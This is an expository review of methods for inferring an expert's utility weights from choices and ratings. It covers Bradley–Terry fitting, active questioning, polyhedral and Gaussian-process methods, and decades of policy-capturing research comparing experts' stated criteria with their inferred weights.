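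- novelty: 4 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.70
- feasibility: −3 × 0.27 + 5 × 0.19 = 0.14

The computer raises both coefficients in roughly these proportions, predicts again and repeats the correction until the shortfalls vanish. The coefficients settle at 0.6 and 0.4, which give w and b as before.

With very few answers, this method fails in a way that is easy to overlook. If the record holds only the choices of E over F and H over G, any weight between 3/7 and 5/7 is consistent with both. The fit then keeps improving as the steadiness b rises, so the best estimate is a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, prevent this by setting an upper limit on b. They also prove that if no utility function of the permitted shape favours the chosen options over the rejected ones, taking all the pairs together,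 the best fit is a person who answers at random.

### Choosing the next question

In active query selection, the statistician uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. In a Bayesian version, the statistician calculates, for each available pair, how probable each answer is and how uncertain the weights would be after that answer. The statistician then asks about the pair with the lowest expected uncertainty.

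For a reviewer whose steadiness is known, the information that one answer gives about w is

b² × p(1 − p) × s²

where p is the chance that she picks the first proposal, and s is how much the difference in utility changes when w goes from 0 to 1. The term p(1 − p) is largest at an exact tie. The term s² is large when the proposals differ a lot in opposite directions.

| First proposal (n, f) | Second proposal (n, f) | Picks the first | s | Information about w |
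|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 | 5, 4 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| E: 8, 3 | F: 4, 6 | 77% | 7 | 8.7 |
| J: 8, 2 | K: 5, 6 | 55% | 7 | 12.1 |
| 10, 0 | 4, 9 | 50% | 15 | 56.3 |

The easiest pair is useless for finding w, because the first proposal is three points better on both criteria and wins by the same margin whatever the value of w. In the most informative pair, one proposal is brilliant but unworkable and the other is dull but safe, and she is equally likely to choose either.

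These figures assume that she is equally steady on every pair. If she finds J and K so hard to compare that her steadiness halves, the information in that answer drops from 12.1 to about 3, well below what the easier pair E and F provides. A selection method that ignores this will keep choosing the questions she answers least steadily. Those questions may also tire her, which would lower her steadiness, b, further.

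Noise also slows the improvement in precision. After a hundred answers to pairs like J and K, the estimate of w has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.03. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 80,000 answers, whereas ten ideal answers would give similar precision.

### More criteria

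With three criteria, two weights determine the third, so the possible weights fill a triangle instead of an interval. Each answer cuts the triangle along a straight line and rules out one side. With more criteria, the region becomes a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and methods that cut it down are called polyhedral.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues published the standard version in 2004 for market research. It finds a central point of the region, the one with the largest product of distances to the walls. It then fits an ellipsoid around that point and looks for two products whose comparison would split the region roughly in half across the ellipsoid's longest axis. The method works well in practice, but nobody had proved that the region always shrinks to a single point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate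 Nonlinear Utility*, point out that successive cuts can be nearly parallel. In a long, thin region they constructed, the first four cuts all shortened the region in the same direction and left another quantity as uncertain as before.

In each round, their own method finds the smallest ball that encloses the region and makes cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to each other. It chooses the cuts first and then works out which pair of options would produce each one. With N criteria, a round takes N − 1 questions and shrinks the ball's radius to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times its previous length, if the person makes no errors.

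That guarantee gives an upper limit on the number of questions. The table shows how many error-free answers are enough to reduce the uncertainty a hundredfold. For comparison, the middle column shows how many it would take if every answer halved the region's volume and the region kept its shape:

| Criteria | Ideal halving | Guaranteed by Wei and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 28 |
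| 5 | 27 | 132 |
| 10 | 60 | 711 |

The ideal number of answers grows in proportion to the number of free weights, while the guaranteed number grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. A reviewer who uses ten criteria might therefore need from sixty to several hundred answers, even if she never makes a mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated customers choosing wireless headsets. Each customer's utility was a weighted sum of price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. The method was not given the weights. It asked each customer 30 questions, which the customers answered without error. After two questions, the estimated weights had the correct signs for every customer, negative for price and positive for the other three features. After about ten, every weight still in the region had the correct sign, although the theory guaranteed this only after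 39. The largest error in the estimated utility of any possible headset fell close to zero within the 30 questions.

The guarantee is thus pessimistic, and four criteria may need only a few dozen good answers. But the test was easy because the customers were very alike. The three weights that the program drew at random had standard deviations of only 0.05. A single wrong answer could also have excluded a customer's true weights. Wei and colleagues mention a compromise by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair that allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong.

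The method also requires invented options. In a small example with three criteria, one question compares an option that scores 0, 0.7 and 0.08 with one that scores 0.7, 0 and 0. A manufacturer can describe an imaginary headset with the scores a question needs, but a funder with forty real proposals can only look for a pair that comes close to the desired cut.

### When utility is not a weighted sum

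All the procedures so far assume that an extra point of novelty is always worth the same. But a reviewer may care a lot whether feasibility is 2 or 4 and hardly at all whether it is 7 or 9. A Gaussian process can represent such a preference without anyone choosing the shape of the utility function in advance. It is a probability distribution over functions, based on the assumption that similar proposals have similar utilities. A formula called a kernel determines how quickly the similarity in utility fades as proposals become more different.

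When the reviewer picks E over F, the model raises its estimates for E and similar proposals, and lowers its estimates for F and proposals similar to F. Its estimate for a proposal unlike either barely changes and remains very uncertain. After many answers, the model has a best estimate and a margin of error for every proposal, and the margins show where another question would help most. The slope of the fitted surface at any point gives the rate at which the reviewer trades novelty for feasibility there, even if there is no single w.

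Benavoli describes nine models of this kind, which differ mainly in how they treat apparent irrationality. Some assume normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did. One assumes the person cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close, and another assumes she has several conflicting utility functions. The main drawback is computing time. In the basic version it grows with the cube of the amount of data, so twice as many observations take about eight times as long. With approximations, they can take only about twice as long.

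Neural networks scale more easily and can take in raw material such as text or the structure of a molecule. The network reads one option and produces a single number, its score. The same network, with the same internal settings, then scores the other option. The difference between the scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the settings to reduce the average of

log(1 + exp(u(rejected) − u(chosen)))

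This penalty is large when the network scores the rejected option much higher, and close to zero when it scores the chosen option much higher. Researchers have trained such a network on medicinal chemists' choices between molecules.

Like any utility function, such a network cannot reproduce circular preferences. If the reviewer always picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each proposal wins half of its comparisons with the other two, so the best-fitting scores are equal. In an informal experiment, a small network trained on comparisons from a ranked list recovered the right order even when about a tenth of the choices were random. When the choices contained a loop, the network gave the items in the loop similar scores and kept the rest of the order approximately right.

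This is useful if the loop comes from options that the person can barely tell apart, but misleading if her preferences are firm and circular, because the model then gives even odds for a pair that she always decides the same way.

A statistician can measure how circular the reviewer's choices are. Suppose the statistician converts her choice frequencies into margins and finds that X beats Y by 3, Y beats Z by 2 and Z beats X by 1. These margins split in exactly one way into a part that comes from utilities and a circular part that is the same for every pair around the loop. The utilities are 1 for X and 0 for Y and Z, and the circular part adds 2 to each margin. A computer would easily find this utility function, but it accounts for the smaller part of her behaviour.

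### Simulations with errors

Chen and Liu tested recovery with a simulated person who makes mistakes. She chooses between gambles with prizes of up to $100,000. Her utility for money rises from 0 to 1 and flattens as the amounts grow, so the first $10,000 matters far more to her than the last. The program adds random noise to the expected utility of each gamble, and she picks the one with the higher total. The fitting method estimates the height of her utility curve at a set of dollar amounts, together with the size of the noise. It is not given the curve's formula, but it constrains the curve to rise and never become steeper.

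The noise in this simulation has a scale of 10, while utilities differ by at most 1, so the simulated decision-maker picks the better gamble only 52.5% of the time, even when choosing between the best and the worst. In one simulated choice, she prefers a 45% chance of $3,800 to a gamble with a 70% chance of at least $42,500. By contrast, Chen and Liu cite evidence that people choosing between gambles are consistent about 75–85% of the time.

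In one experiment, the method estimated the curve at 200 points, and the results were averages over 30 runs. The errors below are for utility divided by the noise scale. On that measure, the true curve runs from 0 to 0.1.

| Number of answers | Largest error, varied questions | Largest error, redundant questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The errors fall steadily, as the theory predicts. But after 1,000 answers, the largest error is still greater than the full height of the true curve, so a flat curve, which represents no preferences at all, would have a smaller one. Some of the error may come from the estimate of the noise rather than the shape of the curve, since the measure combines them. The experiment supports the claim that more answers improve the estimate, but it provides little evidence about how many answers a real person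 would have to give, because real people are much less noisy.

The comparison between the columns is more useful in practice. The redundant questions left at least one combination of the 200 heights untested, however many answers the person gave, and 1,000 answers to them left about as much total error as 500 to 600 answers to the varied ones. Prior knowledge of the curve's shape also helped. In another experiment, with 50 points and up to 5,000 answers, the estimates improved faster when the method required the curve to rise and flatten than when it allowed any shape.

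Chen and Liu also tried fixing the noise scale at 1 or at 100 when the true value was 10. More answers then brought almost no improvement. This is partly a consequence of the measure, because fixing the scale at 1 forces the top of the estimated curve to be 1 instead of 0.1, however much data there is. The result still matters for reviewers because a statistician who fixes b in advance makes the same kind of commitment.

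Curves are hard to learn even without noise. Wei and colleagues extended their method to a similar curve for a single quantity and let it add points along the way. After 100 error-free answers, some curves that fitted every answer were still wrong by about 0.2 at their worst point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap between the true curve and the worst remaining candidate fell to about 0.02 after 54 answers with one set of starting points and after 80 with the other. The faster run happened to put its first new points where the true curve was steepest. A statistician studying a real person would not know in advance where the curve is steepest.

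In these simulations, the learning method assumed the correct form of utility function. The headset customers added up weighted features, and the gambler maximised expected utility with noise of the assumed shape. Simulations like these can reveal a faulty algorithm, a poor set of questions or a record that is too short, but they cannot show that a real expert has a utility function of the assumed form.

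A reviewer might, for example, reject any proposal that scores below 4 on feasibility and otherwise pick the more novel one. Logistic regression would still fit weights to her choices. It would put all the weight on novelty if every proposal in the round scored at least 4 on feasibility, but would give feasibility a substantial share if many scored lower, even though she followed the same rule both times.

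## Statistical models of expert judgment since 1960

A researcher can compare fitted weights with the true ones in a simulation, but not when studying a real expert. Psychologists have fitted weighted sums to experts' judgments, and these models often predict outcomes such as diagnoses and grades better than the experts do. But models with randomly chosen weights can also predict better than the experts, so this result is little evidence that the fitted weights are the expert's own.

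### Policy capturing

Most of these studies use policy capturing, which means estimating how a judge weighs information by regressing many judgments on the features of the cases. Psychologists call the features cues. A researcher describes every case with the same cues, the expert judges each one, and a computer finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues closest to the judgments. For the reviewer of research proposals, the model would be

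rating = a + b₁·n + b₂·f + error

where n is novelty and f is feasibility. If her rating rises by 0.9 for each extra point of novelty and by 0.6 for each extra point of feasibility, her inferred weight on novelty is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes traced the idea of modeling expert judgment statistically to a 1923 article on corn judges by Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States. Researchers still use this approach. In *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (2022), Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues gave 18 professionals from science-based industry and 26 science students descriptions of 30 invented research collaborations. Each description listed 16 attributes, and the participants rated how attractive the collaboration was.

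Most policy-capturing studies collect ratings, not binary choices. Ratings carry more information, because a 9 and a 3 show how far apart two proposals are as well as which is better. But ratings are also affected by shifts in a reviewer's standards, which mostly cancel out when the reviewer compares proposals side by side. The weights fitted to a reviewer's judgments mean the same thing in both kinds of study, so findings about them from rating studies also matter for models fitted to choices.

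### Paramorphic models

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, reported how well a weighted sum could reproduce two judges' estimates of the intelligence of 100 people, each based on nine pieces of information. The weighted sum correlated 0.95 with one judge's estimates and 0.83 with the other's. When the judges repeated the task several days later, their second estimates correlated 0.88 and 0.84, respectively, with their first. After a correction for this inconsistency, the weighted sum accounted for practically all the systematic variance in the first judge's estimates but left about 18% unexplained in the second's.

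Hoffman warned that even a formula that fit a judge's ratings perfectly would not reveal how the judge thinks. Suppose one judge adds two positive scores, X and Y, and another takes the square root of X² + 2XY + Y². They always reach the same number, so no record of their judgments can show which of them did the simple addition. Hoffman called a formula paramorphic if it reproduces a person's judgments without any claim to reproduce the process behind them. He took the term from mineralogy, where calcite that has formed from aragonite is called a "paramorph" of it. The two minerals have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, so the formula describes each of them correctly but incompletely.

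He did not think this was a defect, because in his view a model did its job if it predicted judgments and led to further testable predictions. This position defends predictive recovery but gives up on structural recovery from the start.

Hoffman described a counselling psychologist, D, who judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said that he paid most attention to extreme scores and that some scores mattered only in pairs. A formula based on this account correlated 0.88 with his judgments, but a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that he was generalising from one person. It is also possible that D described his method accurately and the researchers turned his description into the wrong formula.

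### Models that outperform the judge they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert, even though it leaves out part of how the expert thinks. He used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per patient, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

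On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' scores correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the clinician they were based on, and no clinician's correlation exceeded the model's by more than about 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

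His explanation was that a model applies the same weights to every case, while a person's judgment varies from day to day. Suppose the reviewer's true utilities correlate 0.5 with how well projects later turn out. Her ratings correlate only 0.8 with her utilities, because she is sometimes tired or has just read an unusually strong proposal. If these slips are unrelated to how the projects turn out, her ratings correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the outcomes. If the slips are also unrelated to the cues, they average out when a computer fits weights to hundreds of ratings. The fitted model then follows her utilities, and its correlation with the outcomes comes close to 0.5.

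Psychologists break this down further with the lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them, and Rₛ is the same measure for the judgments. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgments, so it is positive if the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum misses. The judge's model, which is the weighted sum that predicts the judgments, has a correlation of G·Rₑ with the outcomes.

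For Goldberg's clinicians, the averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The models therefore scored 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by Rₛ lowers this to 0.24, and the second half of the equation adds back about 0.05. The typical clinician therefore had some valid insight that the model lacked, but it added less accuracy than inconsistency took away.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe Rₛ as closely related to occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case from one occasion to another. But a clinician who applied a complicated rule with perfect consistency would also have a low Rₛ, because a weighted sum would fit the rule badly. There is evidence of such rules in these data. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed Meehl's ratings and found that formulas based on how widely a patient's scores were scattered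 fitted the ratings better than the weighted sum did. Goldberg's models must therefore have removed some of the clinicians' rules along with their noise.

Another of Goldberg's results still supports the noise explanation. He averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, which cancels much of the noise before any model is fitted. If models outperform clinicians by removing noise, a model of the averaged ratings should do little or no better than the average itself. The model scored 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the average.

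Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg's. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments; the published version (2008) counts 249 tasks. The average correlation with outcomes was 0.55 for judgments and 0.64 for models of the judges. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the researcher supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth took this as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' models.

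Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while models of their judgments classified 72% correctly, and most officers beat their own model. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled the ratios and refitted the models to the same judgments, and 72% of the models beat their officers. Only the scale on which the ratios were added up had changed, and a ratio's weight has meaning only relative to that scale.

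### Random weights

Dawes published his own case, from the University of Oregon, in 1971. Members of the psychology faculty rated 111 graduate students on a scale from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding. The admissions committee's ratings from before the students arrived correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's ratings, while the predictions of a model of the committee correlated 0.25. Because the committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, the 0.19 is based on just 23 students and could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. At the time, Dawes explained the model's advantage much as Goldberg had, saying that the committee followed valid principles poorly and that the model had extracted those principles.

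A year later he withdrew this explanation. "I was wrong," wrote Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. He had asked a research assistant to replace the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. The assistant generated 10,000 such models for each task. Dawes later tabulated the results for five tasks, drawing on work with Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. The figures are correlations with the true outcomes:

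| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students predicting other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Volunteers estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

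The models of the judges beat the average random model in only two of the tasks, and they never beat equal weights. A model can therefore outperform the judge it copies without capturing anything special about how that judge weighs the evidence.

The judges' knowledge still matters, because somebody has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cited a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the individual features that the same doctors had recorded did predict it.

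Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, took the comparison further by separating the weights from the steadiness with which a judge applies them. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had scored each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these overall ratings with two kinds of random scheme. One drew seven random positive weights and used them for every candidate. The other drew seven new weights for each candidate. They ran each scheme 10,000 times and correlated the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance:

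| | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Keeping the random weights constant doubled the correlation in every sample. This is stronger evidence than Goldberg's that consistency is valuable, because the two random schemes differ only in consistency. At Company B, constant random weights beat the psychologists in all 10,000 runs.

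The data can't establish that the psychologists at Company B lacked stable weights, even though they did about as well as someone who reinvents the criteria for each candidate. Each sample mixes the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, with too few from any one of them to analyze separately. If each had firm weights that differed from the others', or if some were stricter than others, the pooled ratings would still look inconsistent. The psychologists may also have reacted to things outside the seven scores, such as a candidate's career history.

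All these comparisons measure success against an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a supervisor's opinion. Predicting an outcome is a different goal from recovering what an expert values. Equal weights might beat the reviewer at predicting which projects will succeed and still be wrong about what she wants to fund.

### Why wrong weights can predict well

The success of random weights has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose that novelty and feasibility are normally distributed across proposals with the same spread, and that ρ is the correlation between them. One reviewer weights them 80/20 and another weights them 50/50. The correlation between the two reviewers' scores is

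r = √((0.5 + 0.5ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ))

and the share of randomly drawn pairs on which they prefer the same proposal is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between novelty and feasibility | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs on which the reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 83% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 74% |

One reviewer might give novelty four times the weight of feasibility while another weights them equally. If proposals that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the other, the two reviewers will still disagree about which proposal is better in only about one pair in nine. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for the fact that accuracy hardly changes when the weights shift slightly from their best values.

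Response noise makes the difference even harder to detect. If the 80/20 reviewer picked the higher-utility proposal 75% of the time, however close the pair, a model with her exact weights would predict 75% of her choices in the first row of the table, and a 50/50 model would predict 70%. The real gap would probably be smaller than five points, because the two models disagree mostly on close pairs, where a real reviewer is least consistent.

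The same arithmetic applies to G in the lens model equation. If two cues correlated at 0.5, weights of 80/20 and 50/50 would produce a G of 0.94. The median G of 0.91 that Karelaia and Hogarth found is therefore weak evidence that most judges weight the cues nearly as they should.

The last row of the table matters for research proposals because bold ideas are often harder to carry out. Dawes noted that the insensitivity to weights seems to hold as long as the cues are not negatively correlated. When they are, wrong weights reduce predictive accuracy more, which makes rough weights less reliable for prediction but helps a statistician find the right ones.

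A weighted sum can also predict well when the true rule is not a sum. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three quantities correlated 0.97 with that value. According to Dawes, weighted sums closely approximate almost any rule in which more of each cue is better, whatever the values of the other cues.

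Measurement error brings decision rules even closer to weighted sums. Dawes and Mark Gold considered a rule that accepts a case only if it passes a threshold on each of two cues, such as a funder's requirement of at least a 6 on both novelty and feasibility. With exact scores, the boundary between acceptance and rejection has a sharp corner. As the scores become less exact, the best boundary curves and eventually comes close to the straight line of a weighted sum. Dawes concluded that weighted sums are very useful for making decisions but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit nearly any data.

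### Cues that vary together

Correlated cues make it hard to tell even which cues an expert uses. Hoffman gave a numerical example that works equally well for proposals. Suppose a reviewer's ratings correlate 0.4 with novelty and not at all with length, while novelty and length correlate at 0.71. Regression gives standardised weights of 0.8 to novelty and −0.57 to length. It seems strange that length gets so much weight when it is uncorrelated with the ratings.

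Hoffman's remedy was to measure a cue's importance by multiplying its weight by its correlation with the judgments and dividing by the share of variance that the whole model explains. By this measure, novelty has an importance of 1 and length has none. But a reviewer who penalised long proposals could produce the same figures if longer proposals were also more novel, because the gain from novelty would cancel out the penalty for length. Hoffman's measure would then assign no importance to a criterion the reviewer uses every time.

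The regression weights are the better guide in that case, but estimating them takes a lot of data. If two cues correlate at 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many judgments to estimate each weight as precisely as if the cues were uncorrelated. With fewer judgments, one cue tends to show a clear effect while the other's effect can't be distinguished from chance.

Earlier studies had repeatedly found that experts seemed to rely on only a handful of cues. In *Livestock Judges* (1978), Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau showed how misleading such findings can be. They asked experienced livestock judges to rate the breeding quality of young female pigs. When the judges worked from written descriptions in which 11 characteristics varied independently, the analysis showed that they used nearly all of them. When the same judges rated photographs of real pigs, whose characteristics tend to be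 correlated, the analysis detected the use of only a few.

The difference between the two tasks probably comes from correlations among a real pig's characteristics, not from a change in what the judges knew. When a few characteristics predict the rest, the regression attributes little to the others. A short list of significant cues may therefore describe the sample of cases better than it describes the expert. The comparison is imperfect because a written list also draws attention to characteristics that a judge might overlook in a photograph. Varying the characteristics independently also produces combinations that no farmer would ever see, and an expert may not judge an impossible pig by the same rule as a real one.

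### A simple rule for bail decisions

Some researchers doubt that experts weigh cues at all. Mandeep Dhami, in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), studied bail decisions in two London courts. She compared a model that weighed and added many facts about each case with a much simpler rule. In one court, the rule was to check, in order, whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had. The first "yes" led to a restrictive decision without further checks. If all three answers were "no", the defendant got unconditional bail.

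In both courts, the simple rule predicted the decisions better than the weighted model did. Dhami concluded that the courts were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and earlier courts instead of weighing the facts of the case themselves, as they were legally expected to do.

Her finding is good evidence about which information mattered, but less decisive about how the courts combined it. A weighted sum that gives one point for each "yes" to the three questions, and restricts bail when the total is at least one, makes the same decision as the step-by-step rule in every case, even though it always uses all three answers. A court that stopped at the first "yes" and one that added up the points would leave identical records, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as the order in which the magistrates looked at the information.

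## When experts' stated criteria differ from their choices

An expert's account of her criteria often differs from the weights a statistician infers from her judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain a choice by reporting a plausible cause for it rather than by recalling how they made it.

In one demonstration, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Unlike knit or sheerness, position doesn't seem a plausible reason to like a stocking.

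If people work out their reasons like this, outsiders should be able to do it as well as they can. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an invented application for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women who read the file rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For likeability, the readers' reports correlated 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses but −0.31 with the details' actual effects. For intelligence, both groups were almost exactly right, presumably because everyone knows what is supposed to indicate intelligence.

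These correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they are weak evidence of how well any one reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. But the experiment set a useful standard: an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's.

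Nisbett and Wilson found that experts reported their criteria somewhat more accurately. In earlier studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, stated weights differed seriously from inferred weights but were usually somewhat related to them. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since a broker can recite the rules he learned without observing himself. They suggested asking brokers what weights a colleague uses, and checking whether those answers predict the brokers' own inferred weights as well as their stated weights do.

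### Stockbrokers and doctors

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two young stockbrokers. Broker A picked 11 factors, such as the trend in profit margins, as the fewest he could comfortably use to recommend a stock, and gave an elaborate reason for each. Both brokers then rated 128 invented companies described by these factors, each either high or low, or rising or falling. Slovic combined the factors so that he could separate their effects on the ratings. Only six of the 11 had a statistically significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings. Broker A had recommended Broker B for the study as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32.

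After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors by importance. Broker A knew his own weights by one of Slovic's two measures but not by the other. The first measure was how far the average rating moved when a factor changed. The second was the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explained, which depends on the square of that movement. If one factor moves the rating by two points and another by one, the first measure splits their importance 67 to 33 and the second splits it 80 to 20. Broker A's points matched the first measure closely and Broker B's matched it less well, but neither broker's points came close to the second.

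Slovic preferred the first measure for this reason, assuming that experts should have some insight into their own weights. But a researcher who chooses a measure because it agrees with the experts can't then cite that agreement as evidence of the experts' insight.

Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of some patterns in his ratings and asked him to explain them. A high dividend had counted in a company's favour when profit margins were falling and against it when they were rising. Broker A said that a company with rising margins should be putting its money into growth. His explanation makes financial sense, but he gave it after seeing the graph, so he may have been working out a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson describe.

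Two brokers are too few to support conclusions about brokers in general. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman reported another experiment in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), but told readers to treat it as an illustration of the method because of limitations in its subjects and cases.

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) studied a larger group, 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. The researchers showed them 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and asked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The screen listed 13 facts about each patient, and the researchers kept the correlation between any two facts below 0.2. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the doctors which way each fact had pushed their decisions and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 10.

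| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors with a significant positive weight (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Favourable attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Most of the errors were overstatements of how much a fact had mattered. The inferred weight was usually close to zero for facts that a doctor said had played no part, but it could be either large or close to zero for facts that a doctor said had mattered a great deal.

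Some of this gap is statistical, because the right-hand column leaves out many doctors who gave a fact a little weight. If the 13 facts together explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a true weight of 0.1 would reach significance only about a third of the time. But the doctors had claimed to give family history more than a little weight. Their median rating for it was 7, compared with 9 for cholesterol, while the average inferred weights were 0.06 and 0.38.

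Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to weigh so many at once. If so, they reported what they knew about heart disease but, when prescribing, used only the part they could apply from case to case.

### Nineteen chemists

*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) found an even wider gap among 19 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists received about 4,000 fragments, which are small molecules that can be built up into drugs, in eight batches over two months. They marked the ones they would be willing to develop, rather than comparing them in pairs. The instructions were deliberately vague and set no target number, and the share that each chemist accepted ranged from 7% to 97%.

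The researchers fitted two models to each chemist's selections: a semi-naive Bayesian classifier, which adds up the evidence from separate features and combinations of features, and a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees. They grouped the features into 14 types of information, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. In a questionnaire afterwards, the chemists reported using 8.1 types on average, while the Bayesian classifiers used 2.1 and the random forests used 1.6. Every chemist named at least one property that neither model used. The two models tended to agree about which types mattered to a given chemist, but the chemists' own reports had no systematic relation to either model.

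One participant, chemist 3, named several properties but not size, even though the software displayed the number of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) by default. Yet the number of atoms in a fragment was the best predictor of this chemist's selections, and the chemist tended to choose larger fragments.

Another participant, chemist 10, wrote a list of desirable features before seeing the first batch and used it as a reminder throughout. Most of the list concerned rings, and rings did predict the chemist's selections. But chemist 10 also reported several criteria that the models did not detect.

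Kutchukian and colleagues checked that their methods could detect more than one or two types of information by running them on simulated chemists who used up to four and made mistakes 5% of the time. The methods could identify at least four. This is good evidence that the low counts were not caused by the method, but the real task was harder. When the same fragment appeared in two batches, the real chemists' selections matched only moderately, and that much inconsistency could hide a minor criterion. The researchers also removed redundant features from the models, so a criterion that correlated with a stronger one could drop out.

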